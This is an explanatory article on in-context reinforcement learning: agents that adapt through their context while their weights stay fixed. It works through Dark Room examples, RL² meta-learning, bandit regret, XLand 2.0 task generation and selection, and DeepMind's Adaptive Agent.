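# In-context reinforcement learning: agents that adapt without weight updates

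## Learning from experience without changing the weights

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of an artificial agent to improve at an unfamiliar task by trial and error while the weights of its neural network, the numbers that ordinary training adjusts, stay fixed. What the agent learns about the task is in a running record of its observations, actions and rewards, which the network rereads each time it chooses an action. Laskin, Wang and colleagues coined the term in the 2022 DeepMind paper *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, though the idea goes back at least to 2016.

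Learning without weight updates is attractive largely because it is fast. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of experience, and it needs a great deal of experience. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) put the time needed to master one Atari game at nearly 40 days of nonstop play, compared with about two hours for a human player. They attributed the gap largely to the agent's lack of prior knowledge, which meant it had to learn everything about the world from scratch.

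### An agent in a dark room

At each step $t$, an agent receives an observation from its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability, given what the agent has observed. An episode is one attempt at the task, from one reset of the environment to the next. The return is the discounted sum of the episode's rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The examples below set $\gamma$ to 1, so the return is the total reward.

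Laskin and colleagues tested their agents in, among other places, an environment called Dark Room. It is a grid of 9 by 9 cells, one of which is the goal. The agent observes its own coordinates and nothing else, so the goal is invisible. It has five actions (left, right, up, down, stay), an episode lasts 20 steps, and every episode starts in the centre. Each position of the goal makes a different task, which gives 81 tasks. Suppose that every step on the goal pays 1 and every other step pays 0. (A harder variant has a 17 by 17 grid and pays only once.)

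Suppose the goal is three columns and two rows from the centre, five moves away. An agent that knows this arrives on its fifth step and stays, so it receives a reward of 1 on each of steps 5 to 20, for a return of 16. An agent that does not know the goal's location has to search the 80 cells besides the centre. It can reach at most 20 of them in a 20-step episode, so visiting them all takes at least four episodes. Four are enough, because the 80 cells can be divided into four 4-by-5 blocks arranged in a pinwheel around the centre, and the agent can sweep one block per episode, row by row.

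If the goal's block comes third, this methodical agent earns nothing in its first two episodes. In the third, it reaches the goal at step 11, stays there and earns 10. From the fourth episode on, it walks straight to the goal and earns 16 each time.

### Reading back the past

The agent can do better in the fourth episode than in the first only if it keeps information about the goal's position across resets. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models and most of the agents in this field, the context holds this information. The context is the sequence of past observations, actions and rewards that the network can read when it picks the next action. It has a finite length, and once it is full the oldest steps drop out. If it held only the current episode, the agent would start every episode knowing no more about the goal's position than it did at the start of the first.

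Reading happens through an operation called attention. The network turns each step in the context into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and it turns the current step into a query. It then compares the query with every key and returns an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matched:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

Here $D$ is the length of the lists, and softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. At the start of the fourth episode in Dark Room, the record holds 60 steps, ten of which earned a reward. To illustrate the mechanism with invented figures, suppose training has shaped the network so that the current query scores 6 against a rewarded step and 0 against any other. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the ten rewarded steps together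 get 4,034 parts out of 4,084, or 99 per cent of the attention weight. The result is almost purely information about the goal cell, which later layers can turn into a direction to walk. Laskin and colleagues plotted the attention of their trained transformers on a related task with a hidden key and door, and saw it spread over steps from several earlier episodes.

### Four ways to reach the goal

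An agent can reach the goal without learning from experience, because it may succeed at the first attempt. In Dark Room that takes luck, since one sweep covers a quarter of the candidate cells. But if the goal were painted red and the agent could see the grid, a well-trained policy would earn 16 in its first episode and in every later one. That score would not be evidence of learning from experience, because the agent would have nothing left to find out. Laskin and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing environments where the agent has to discover the task through exploration and reward.

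Copying a demonstration also differs from learning from experience. If the context contains an expert's episode, with five moves and then fifteen steps of staying put, an agent that only copies it earns 16. If the context contains a clumsy episode that reaches the goal at step 11, the same agent keeps earning 10. In a version of this test, Laskin and colleagues took episodes from different points in another agent's training, from near-random to near-expert, and placed them in the contexts of two transformers. The transformer trained only on expert episodes improved slightly and then stayed at about the level of the episodes it was given. The transformer trained on whole learning histories, which record agents progressing from unskilled to competent, improved on every starting point until it was close to optimal.

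Then there is fine-tuning, which does involve trial and error but stores the result elsewhere. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set the two kinds of adaptation side by side:

$$\text{fine-tuning: }\ \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L} \qquad\qquad \text{in context: }\ a_t\sim\pi_{\theta}(\,\cdot\mid o_t,C_t)$$

On the left, the agent uses its past episodes to make a small change to the weights $\theta$, with step size $\alpha$, in the direction that lowers a training loss $\mathcal{L}$. On the right, the context $C_t$ contains the same episodes, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ picks the action $a_t$ from that context and the current observation $o_t$. The weights stay fixed, and only the network's input changes. If someone erases the record after the fourth episode, the fine-tuned agent still walks to the goal, but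 the in-context agent has to search for it again.

The remaining case is an agent that improves through its own trial and error with fixed weights, as in the sequence 0, 0, 10, 16. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that some pretrained agents solve new tasks, without any change to their parameters, by conditioning on context such as their own history. The usual hypothesis is that the network carries out some reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single run from input to output that produces an action. The survey uses "in-context reinforcement learning" for this forward-pass behaviour and "in-context improvement" for its visible consequence, a rise in performance as relevant experience accumulates in the context.

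This definition assumes that the forward pass implements a learning algorithm. Researchers can measure the rising returns, but they have to infer the algorithm from them. Run and Ding prefer to define in-context reinforcement learning by behaviour: a model with fixed parameters uses its interaction history to infer the structure of the task and choose better actions later. This is a safer starting point because it lets us say that an agent improves in context without first deciding how.

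### The slow loop and the fast loop

An untrained transformer does not adapt in Dark Room. It gains this ability through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes this training as two nested loops. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm is a function $f$ that maps the data gathered so far to a policy. People normally design $f$ by hand, but in meta-reinforcement learning a slow outer loop learns it. The learned $f$ then runs as a fast inner loop on each task.

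The RL² method of Duan and colleagues shows the arrangement in its simplest form. It uses a recurrent network, which carries its memory forward as a list of numbers instead of rereading a record, but the loops are the same. To train an agent on Dark Room, the program would set aside, say, 21 of the 81 goals for testing and draw one of the other 60 at random. The agent would play ten episodes with that goal, keeping its memory through each reset. This run of episodes on one task is a lifetime. (Duan and colleagues call it a "trial", a word that some later papers use for a single episode.) When the lifetime ends, the outer loop adjusts the weights to make a high total reward more likely, wipes the memory and draws another goal. After many lifetimes, the weights are frozen and the agent attempts the 21 held-out goals, using only its memory to adapt.

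What makes this produce a learner is the quantity that the outer loop maximises:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

$M$ is a task drawn from the task distribution $p(M)$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $H$ is the number of episodes in a lifetime. The sum runs over the whole lifetime. If it ran over one episode and the memory were erased at each reset, training could at best produce a good fixed search route. With ten episodes in the sum, two episodes without reward are worthwhile if they help the agent find the reward later. The methodical searcher ends up with 122 out of a possible 160, while an agent that searches the same wrong block ten times ends up with nothing. Beck and colleagues add that designers sometimes leave the first few episodes out of the sum. Low rewards in those episodes then don't count against the agent, so it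 can learn to take larger risks while it explores.

Beck and colleagues illustrate the purpose of meta-reinforcement learning with a robot chef. Each kitchen has its own layout, and pots and spices are out of sight in cupboards. Meta-reinforcement learning would train the robot in many kitchens so that it learns how to find its way around a new one. If the robot were instead trained in a single kitchen and fine-tuned in the customer's, nothing in the original training would prepare it for the fine-tuning. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the outer loop needs far more data than ordinary training does, and that because it fits the inner loop to the training tasks, the result may work less well on other kinds of tasks.

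The outer loop doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. Laskin and colleagues' method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer to predict the actions in other agents' learning histories. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) kept reinforcement learning in the outer loop but moved training to a large simulated world of generated tasks.

### Bandits and regret

In Dark Room, the agent has to find out where the reward is and also walk there. The multi-armed bandit removes the walking. At every step the agent pulls one of the same $k$ levers, or arms, each of which gives a reward with its own fixed, unknown probability. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call bandits the most basic sequential decision problems with a trade-off between exploration (trying arms that might be better) and exploitation (staying with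 the arm that has done best so far). The agent sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls, so its choice of arm also determines what it can learn.

The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost in comparison with always taking the best action. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the expected regret after $T$ pulls as

$$R_T=T\mu^{*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{j(t)}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{j(t)}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$. Take two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.4. Each pull of the worse arm costs 0.3 on average. An agent that chooses at random for 100 pulls makes about 50 such mistakes, a regret of 15. An agent that tries each arm ten times and then commits to the one that paid more often loses 3 on the trials and about 2 more, on average, for the occasions when it commits to the wrong arm.

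A greedy agent, which pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward, does badly here. With probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 per cent, the good arm yields 0 on its first pull and the bad arm yields 1. The good arm's average is then 0 and the bad arm's always stays above 0, so the agent never pulls the good arm again. Its regret is 29.7 after 100 pulls and keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls, whereas the regret of a good bandit algorithm grows only with the logarithm of that number.

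Regret can also be calculated for Dark Room. An agent that knew the goal from the start would earn 16 in every episode. The methodical searcher earns 0, 0, 10 and then 16 in each later episode, so its total regret is 16 + 16 + 6 = 38. Because the best possible reward does not depend on what the agent does, maximising reward over a lifetime is equivalent to minimising regret, as Duan and colleagues note for their own objective. On bandits with 5 arms and 100 pulls, their network collected an average total reward of 78.7, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7.

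### A learning algorithm, or recall?

Two different agents could produce scores like these. One has learned a procedure for searching unvisited cells, noting where a reward arrived, and returning there by the shortest path. The other has memorized a route to each goal it met in training and uses the first reward to select the right one. If training covered all 81 goals, both agents could earn identical returns in Dark Room.

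Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis about the early systems, which coped only with tasks close to their training tasks. It holds that the network finds the most similar training task and acts as if it were in that one. For more recent agents, *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats some reinforcement-learning process in the forward pass as the only plausible explanation. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) supports a similar view with a bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues. The odd-numbered arms were better 95 per cent of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms were in testing. The transformer did nearly as well as the standard algorithm it had learned to imitate. This result counts against plain memorisation, but it is weaker evidence for a general algorithm, because the test bandits had the same ten arms and the even-numbered arms had occasionally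 been better in training.

However, when Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, flipped, randomised or deleted the rewards in language models' contexts, the models improved almost as much as with the original rewards. Those models had not been trained on anything like Dark Room, so the finding does not apply directly to agents that have been through the two loops, but it does show that performance can improve in context for reasons that have very little to do with reward.

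Run and Ding suggest keeping the observation the same, swapping the context, and checking whether the agent's actions improve in the direction that the new evidence supports. In Dark Room, an agent whose record now puts the reward in the opposite corner should turn round. An agent that ignores its record would fail this test. But the agent with a procedure and the agent with a store of routes would both turn round, so it is still unclear whether the fast loop is a learning algorithm in its own right or a way of recalling what the slow loop has already put into the weights.

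## Building a set of tasks that cannot be solved without trial and error

The training tasks strongly affect whether the slow loop produces an agent that searches or one that stores routes, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward on them. In the version of Dark Room with a visible red goal, training would not push the network to read its record of earlier episodes. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, distinguishes multi-task reinforcement learning, in which the agent observes the goal's location and a task label, from meta-reinforcement learning, in which it observes neither.

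Hiding the task does not help much if there are only a few tasks. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses a 10-by-10 Dark Room, with 80 goals for training and the other 20 for testing. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 80 goals apart, and a modern network can easily store a route to each. A better set of tasks would leave the decisive facts out of the observation and be too large and varied to memorise. DeepMind designed XLand 2.0, the simulated world in which it trained the Adaptive Agent, to do both.

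### Worlds, goals and production rules

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original XLand. Each task combines a world, a goal for each player and the policies of any other players. A program builds the world by assembling a landscape from three-dimensional tiles and placing players and movable objects in it. The objects come in three colours and four shapes, and each player sees the world through a first-person camera. A goal is built from predicates, which are statements about the world that are either true or false, such as "the player is near a purple sphere". The player earns a reward on every step at which its goal holds. The same goal can be trivial if the player starts beside the sphere and hard if the sphere is out of sight on another level.

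The player can read its goal, and objects follow the same physics in every task. Stooke and colleagues wanted agents that did well at the first attempt, and they left the reward out of the agent's observations. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) wanted tasks on which a first attempt would often fail, so in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* they added production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed objects appear. If the list is empty, nothing replaces the objects that disappear. For example, if the condition is "yellow sphere near black cube" and the list is "purple cube, black cube", then when the player carries the sphere to the cube, both disappear and a purple cube and a new black cube appear.

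The agent receives an encoding of the rules along with the camera image, and the designers can blank out parts of it in three ways:

- They can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows that a rule exists but not what triggers it or what it creates.
- They can hide an object, which then appears in every rule as a numbered blank. The numbers let the agent tell one hidden object from another.
- They can hide a predicate. The agent then knows that the yellow sphere and the black cube must stand in some relation, but not whether they have to touch, be near each other or be in line of sight.

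The appendix to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a program that generates single-player tasks. The program picks a random goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractor objects that the chain doesn't use. Then it adds dead-end rules, which consume distractors or necessary ingredients and create only distractors. Triggering one of these can make the goal unreachable for the rest of the episode, so an agent cannot simply combine objects indiscriminately. Finally, the program chooses at random what to hide.

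DeepMind estimates that this system allows at least $10^{40}$ tasks. By a rough count, twelve kinds of object and seven predicates give about 1,000 conditions. Each rule pairs a condition with up to three objects it creates, so there are nearly two million possible rules. That gives about $10^{31}$ ordered choices of five rules, before counting goals, starting objects and hiding. The estimate of $10^{40}$ overstates the variety, because swapping yellow and purple throughout a task produces another task that poses the same problem.

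### Wrong Pair Disappears

DeepMind also wrote some test tasks by hand, including one called Wrong Pair Disappears. The player's goal is to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One of the two hidden rules creates the cube, and the other destroys its ingredients. The landscape also has one-way drops and limited visibility.

Suppose the objects are a yellow sphere, a purple pyramid and a black pyramid (an invented example). Bringing the sphere near the purple pyramid creates the black cube, but bringing it near the black pyramid makes both objects vanish. The agent knows its goal and knows that two rules exist, but it cannot tell from its observations which pyramid to use. If it chooses the black one, it gets no reward for that episode. The reset then puts every object back where it was and leaves the rules unchanged, so an agent that remembers the mistake can try the purple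 pyramid next.

In the run that Bauer and colleagues illustrate, the Adaptive Agent scored 0, 13 and 16 in three 20-second episodes. It hit the dead end in the first, found a solution in the second and carried it out more efficiently in the third. The scores resemble the 0, 0, 10, 16 of the methodical searcher in Dark Room, but the Adaptive Agent had to discover what its actions do as well as where things are.

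A lucky agent might choose the right pair at once, so such a task is not strictly unsolvable without trial and error. The effect of luck is easy to calculate in another hand-written task, 3 Spheres Jumbled. Holding one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the ten-second limit leaves time to reach only one sphere. An agent without memory can do no better than one success in three, however many episodes it plays. An agent that remembers its earlier choices succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third. The outer loop can reinforce the use of memory only on tasks like this one, where memory increases the reward an agent can earn.

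### Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

Most randomly drawn XLand tasks are too hard or too easy to be of much use. An agent gets no reward to learn from if it never reaches the goal, and has little left to learn if it always reaches it quickly. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of picking tasks of intermediate difficulty.

No-op filtering compares the agent with a policy that does nothing at all (a "no-op" policy). The program runs each of them ten times on a candidate task, for one episode per run, and accepts the task if four conditions hold:

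1. The no-op policy's best score stays under a ceiling.
2. The agent's score reaches 40 per cent of the episode's duration in at most five runs.
3. The agent beats the no-op policy's best score in at least one run, or falls below its worst score in at least three, by a margin of 1 per cent of the duration.
4. The agent's own best and worst scores differ by at least the same margin.

On Wrong Pair Disappears, the no-op policy earns nothing. An agent that makes the cube early in four runs and fails in the other six meets all the conditions. Once it makes the cube early in six runs, the filter rejects the task as too easy. The part of condition 3 about falling below the no-op policy covers tasks where the goal is already met at the start and the agent's actions undo it. These tasks are useful as long as the agent does worse than the no-op policy. The ceiling in condition 1 is 1.1 times the episode's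 duration, which seems high enough to admit them.

The other method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. In DeepMind's configuration, the archive holds 1,000 tasks. With probability 0.2, the program draws a task from the archive and trains the agent on it. Otherwise it draws a new task from the pool and measures the agent's performance without training on it. If the new task has a higher estimated regret than the lowest-ranked task in the archive, it replaces that task. Draws from the archive also favour tasks that the program has not measured recently, which keeps the estimates up to date.

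The method has to estimate regret because nobody knows the best possible return on a randomly drawn XLand task. It uses the agent's prediction errors instead. At each step $t$, the network predicts the reward still to come, $\hat v_t$. After the step, it has received $r_t$ and made a new prediction, $\hat v_{t+1}$. The size of the mismatch, averaged over the $N_k$ steps of episode $k$ and then put on a common scale, gives the task's score:

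$$\bar f_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_t\left|\,r_t+\gamma\hat v_{t+1}-\hat v_t\,\right|,\qquad f_k=\frac{\bar f_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the running mean and spread of this error for the $k$-th episode across tasks. Suppose the agent predicts 10 more points as it carries the sphere to the black pyramid. The objects vanish, the agent receives no reward, and its prediction drops to 0, so the error at that step is 10.

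The estimate uses prediction errors from only the last episode of the lifetime. An exploring agent is bound to make such errors in early episodes, and they do not mean that it is playing badly. If it still makes them in the last episode, it has probably failed to learn something that it could have learned from the earlier ones. Bauer and colleagues found that last-episode errors worked better than first-episode errors or an average over all episodes. The estimate is still crude, since prediction errors also tend to grow when an agent earns larger rewards.

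Both methods gave much higher median scores on held-out tasks than uniform sampling from the pool, on the first attempt as well as after several. Prioritised level replay did better than no-op filtering, especially when the agent had many episodes. One likely reason is that the filter selects tasks using single episodes, which can't show whether memory helps, whereas prioritised level replay selects them using what remains to be learned after the agent has adapted. Both methods also selected more complex tasks as training progressed, although neither measures complexity. The comparison used one random seed per agent, which Bauer and colleagues justify by the low variation they saw between seeds.

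Stooke and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of training tasks failed in the original XLand. Researchers are still studying how to select tasks. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) presents methods that use a record of the policy's results on earlier tasks to predict which ones to train on next. These methods apply to meta-reinforcement learning and to choosing prompts for training models on problems with checkable answers.

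### More tasks or more varied tasks?

The size of the task pool also matters, because selection can only choose from the tasks in it. Bauer and colleagues trained agents on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games, where a game is a goal with its production rules) and on a pool of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). They used two network sizes, with 23 million and 75 million transformer parameters. At both sizes, the larger pool raised scores on held-out tasks, most of all on the tasks where the agents did worst. The larger network gained more, which suggests that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool.

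The number of tasks alone cannot explain this result, because no agent could have trained on as much as 6 per cent of even the smaller pool. Each agent trained for 25 billion steps. An episode lasts at least 75 steps, and the program runs each accepted task for at least 30 episodes, which limits an agent to about 11 million tasks. Worlds and games did repeat less often with the larger pool. Over 11 million tasks, an average game would recur about 220 times with the smaller pool and 22 times with the larger one. The benefit probably came from this reduced repetition, but the experiment increased the numbers of worlds and games together, so it cannot separate their effects.

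In a second experiment, Bauer and colleagues kept the number of tasks roughly constant but made them less complex. They replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects, and kept the same kinds of goals and rules. Performance in the empty room began to fall once the transformer had more than 42 million parameters, whereas with varied landscapes it continued to improve up to at least 75 million. The two groups of agents had learned from different teacher networks at the start of training, which may explain some of the difference.

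### Open task sets and random decision problems

Most researchers cannot train at this scale. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) moved the idea to a flat grid, with free code that runs millions of steps per second and ready-made collections of millions of tasks. Goals and rules still combine freely, and the agent still has to discover the rules (*ARM-FM*, 2025). *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) then recorded complete learning histories on nearly 30,000 of these tasks, for researchers who train agents by imitation. The dataset contains 2.5 billion episodes, about 83,000 per task, and took 50,000 GPU hours to produce. Common in-context methods trained on it struggled with new and diverse tasks.

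Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* that many generated task sets vary only surface features, such as textures or targets, and not the underlying structure. Their generator, AnyMDP, randomises the structure. Each task is a set of numbered states and a table that gives, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Purely random tables tend to produce trivial problems, because an agent that acts at random soon reaches the good states. AnyMDP therefore ranks the states, allows moves only between nearby ranks, and places the valuable states at the highest ranks. The chance that a randomly acting agent is in a given state then falls exponentially with the state's rank. If it halved at each rank, the agent would be in the first state about 33,000 times as often as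 in the sixteenth.

The choice of generator greatly affects performance. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of their agent, OmniRL, on AnyMDP and another on Garnet, an older generator of random decision problems. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play 100, the AnyMDP copy scored 91.7 in a 10-by-10 Dark Room and the Garnet copy 75.6, though neither had trained on Dark Room. On a slippery frozen-lake puzzle, they scored 79.5 and 31.3. The Garnet copy was ahead only on Garnet's own problems. But the AnyMDP copy needed about 100 episodes in Dark Room, while the methodical searcher in the smaller room needed at most four to find the goal. The searcher knew in advance how its moves worked and that one cell held the reward, while OmniRL had to learn both.

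Wang and colleagues also varied the number of tasks while holding the amount of data constant. They made four training sets of 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 tasks, all with 16 states and 5 actions. OmniRL learns to predict the best action, so they measured how much its prediction loss fell as the context grew, as a percentage of the loss with no context.

| Training tasks | Largest fall, training tasks | Largest fall, new tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, training tasks | Steps to an 80% fall, new tasks |
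|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

When the network was trained on 100 tasks, the context greatly improved its performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had memorised the tasks and used the context to pick one of them. With training sets of up to 10,000 tasks, long training eventually made performance on new tasks worse, while performance on the training tasks kept improving. With 128,000 tasks, the network did equally well on training tasks and new ones, but it needed about six times as many steps to adapt to a training task as the network trained on 100. A short test on training tasks would therefore favour the network trained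 on 100 tasks, even though it does poorly on new ones.

These figures measure predictions of the best action, not reward, and they come from small problems with discrete states. *ICR-RL* (2025) criticises OmniRL for depending on massive specialised pre-training and for being restricted to discrete environments, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that continuous environments remain a bottleneck. Designers also can't carry the 10,000 figure over to other kinds of task, since XLand-100B has almost three times as many tasks and the agents trained on it still had trouble with new ones.

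## Training by reinforcement learning over repeated episodes

When a set of tasks rewards memory, the most direct way to train an agent to use it is to reinforce whatever earns reward over the agent's whole lifetime. Duan and colleagues, who called this method RL², and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, both published it in November 2016. Both gave a recurrent network more than the current observation. The RL² network also receives its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode, and it keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

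The reward input is essential. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on two-armed bandits, for 20,000 lifetimes of 100 pulls each. With its weights frozen, it had lower regret than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, though higher regret than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from the inputs and left everything else in place, performance fell to chance. (Their curves average the best five of 100 randomly chosen settings of the learning rate and discount factor, so they describe a well-tuned agent, not a typical one.)

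### Why early exploration pays

The lifetime objective is easier to interpret with the rewards grouped by episode:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{(h-1)T}R_h\right]$$

Here $R_h$ is the return of episode $h$, discounted from the start of that episode. As in Dark Room, the agent can spend an episode searching and make up the lost reward in later episodes, but the discount factor limits how much those later episodes count.

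Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has time to open one of two doors per episode. The left door always pays 4. The right door pays 10 every time in 30 per cent of tasks and nothing in the rest. In a single episode the left door is better, since the right one pays only 3 on average. But an agent that tries the right door first can keep using it if it pays and go back to the left one if it doesn't. From the second episode on, this agent earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 on average, compared with 4 for an agent that never explores. Exploring costs 1 in the first episode and gains 1.8 in each later one, so over the lifetime it changes the objective by

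$$-1+1.8\,(g+g^2+\dots+g^{H-1}),\qquad g=\gamma^{T}$$

If episodes last 300 steps and $\gamma$ is 0.999, then $g$ is about 0.74 and exploring increases the discounted return with only two episodes. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $g$ is about 0.05 and exploring never increases the return, however many episodes follow. The agent therefore needs a discount factor high enough for later episodes to count, as well as a memory that is kept across resets.

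Duan and colleagues tested the method with camera images in small random mazes, where the agent had two episodes to find a hidden target and lost a little reward with every step. Successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. When the agent continued for three more episodes, which it had never done in training, its routes stayed at about 43 steps. It still occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again. Performance varied greatly with the random initial weights, and these figures come from the best run.

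On random decision problems with 10 states and 5 actions, RL² beat the best hand-designed algorithm over 10 episodes, earning a total reward of 156 against 150, but fell behind over 100 episodes, earning 1,914 against 1,974. Duan and colleagues concluded that the outer loop's learning problem becomes harder as the lifetime grows.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind applied the same objective to the generated tasks of XLand 2.0. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the training in detail. The Adaptive Agent acts seven or eight times per second. At each step it receives:

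- a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels from its first-person camera, and readings of whether and how firmly it is holding an object;
- its goal and whatever the task reveals of the production rules;
- its previous action and the reward that followed;
- the time left in the current episode and the number of episodes still to come.

Small networks encode these inputs and combine them into one list of numbers per step, which goes to a Transformer-XL. This transformer variant saves some of its earlier computations instead of repeating them. Each of its six layers keeps its inputs from the last 300 steps and attends to them. The saved inputs of the upper layers already contain information from earlier steps, so information can in theory travel back 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps. Training lifetimes have one to six episodes of at most 300 steps each, so even the longest lifetime fits within this range.

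The outer loop uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Muesli. From the transformer's output at step $t$, a small recurrent network predicts the reward $\hat r$, the value $\hat v$ (the discounted reward still to come) and the policy $\hat\pi$, for the current step and for each of the next four. Training reduces three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\sum_{i=0}^{4}(\hat r_i^{\,t}-r_{t+i})^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_v=\sum_{i=0}^{4}(\hat v_i^{\,t}-G_{t+i})^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^{\,t+i}_{\text{target}}\,\|\,\hat\pi_i^{\,t}\right)$$

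The reward loss compares each predicted reward with the actual one. The value loss compares the predicted value with an estimate $G$, which combines observed rewards with the network's own later predictions. The policy loss uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to move the policy towards an improved version of itself. To compute the improved policy, Muesli first estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. It then rescales and caps the advantage, and multiplies the action's probability by $e$ raised to the result. If two actions start out equally likely and their capped advantages are +1 and −1, their target probabilities are 88 and 12 per cent. The cap keeps one lucky reward from changing the policy drastically. Muesli also adds a more conventional policy-gradient loss for the current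 step.

DeepMind trained two main agents this way. The single-player agent had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the transformer. It trained for 100 billion steps, or about 420 years of play if each step is one observation. This took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPUv3 chips, and the agent was still improving at the end. The second agent had 533 million parameters, 265 million of them in the transformer, and trained for 70 billion steps on a mixture of single-player tasks and cooperative two-player tasks.

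With its weights frozen, the single-player agent scored higher on more than 80 per cent of held-out tasks when it had more episodes to practise. Its first attempts were also as good as those of an agent trained only on single-episode lifetimes, so learning to adapt had not made them worse.

The Adaptive Agent clearly explores, but there is also little evidence that it gives up reward to do so. In the example with two doors, the best agent opens the left door if it has one episode and the right door if it has eight, so its average first-episode score is lower when it has eight. The Adaptive Agent can read how many episodes remain, yet its first-episode scores were almost identical with one episode and with eight. Bauer and colleagues say this may be the best policy for XLand, but they also suspect that it results from the discount factor and from counting the reward of every episode in training.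 In many XLand tasks, exploring probably doesn't conflict with getting reward. When the rules are hidden and nothing gives reward yet, trying a pyramid is both the best chance of an immediate reward and the best way to learn.

### Copying a smaller teacher

Large transformers did not train well from scratch. In the two-player setting, after 22 billion steps, an agent with a 265-million-parameter transformer scored much worse than one with a 23-million-parameter transformer trained the same way. Bauer and colleagues solved this with kickstarting. They first trained a small teacher by reinforcement learning alone. Then, for the large agent's first four billion steps, they added a loss that pulled its action probabilities towards those the teacher would have used after the same history. The large agent still chose its own actions during this period. With this start, the 265-million-parameter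 transformer clearly outperformed the 23-million-parameter one.

They speculate that an agent early in training learns from the poor experience its own weak policy produces, and that the internal features it builds then get in its way later. This would explain why a teacher helps, since a competent policy gives the new network something better to fit from the start. It does not by itself explain why the problem was worse for the larger network.

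The comparison after 22 billion steps doesn't count the steps used to train the teacher. Bauer and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which the teacher and student each had 23 million transformer parameters, and counted the experience of both. The student still scored much higher than the teacher did when it continued training for the same total number of steps. A third generation improved further, but by less.

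### Memory, size and longer lifetimes

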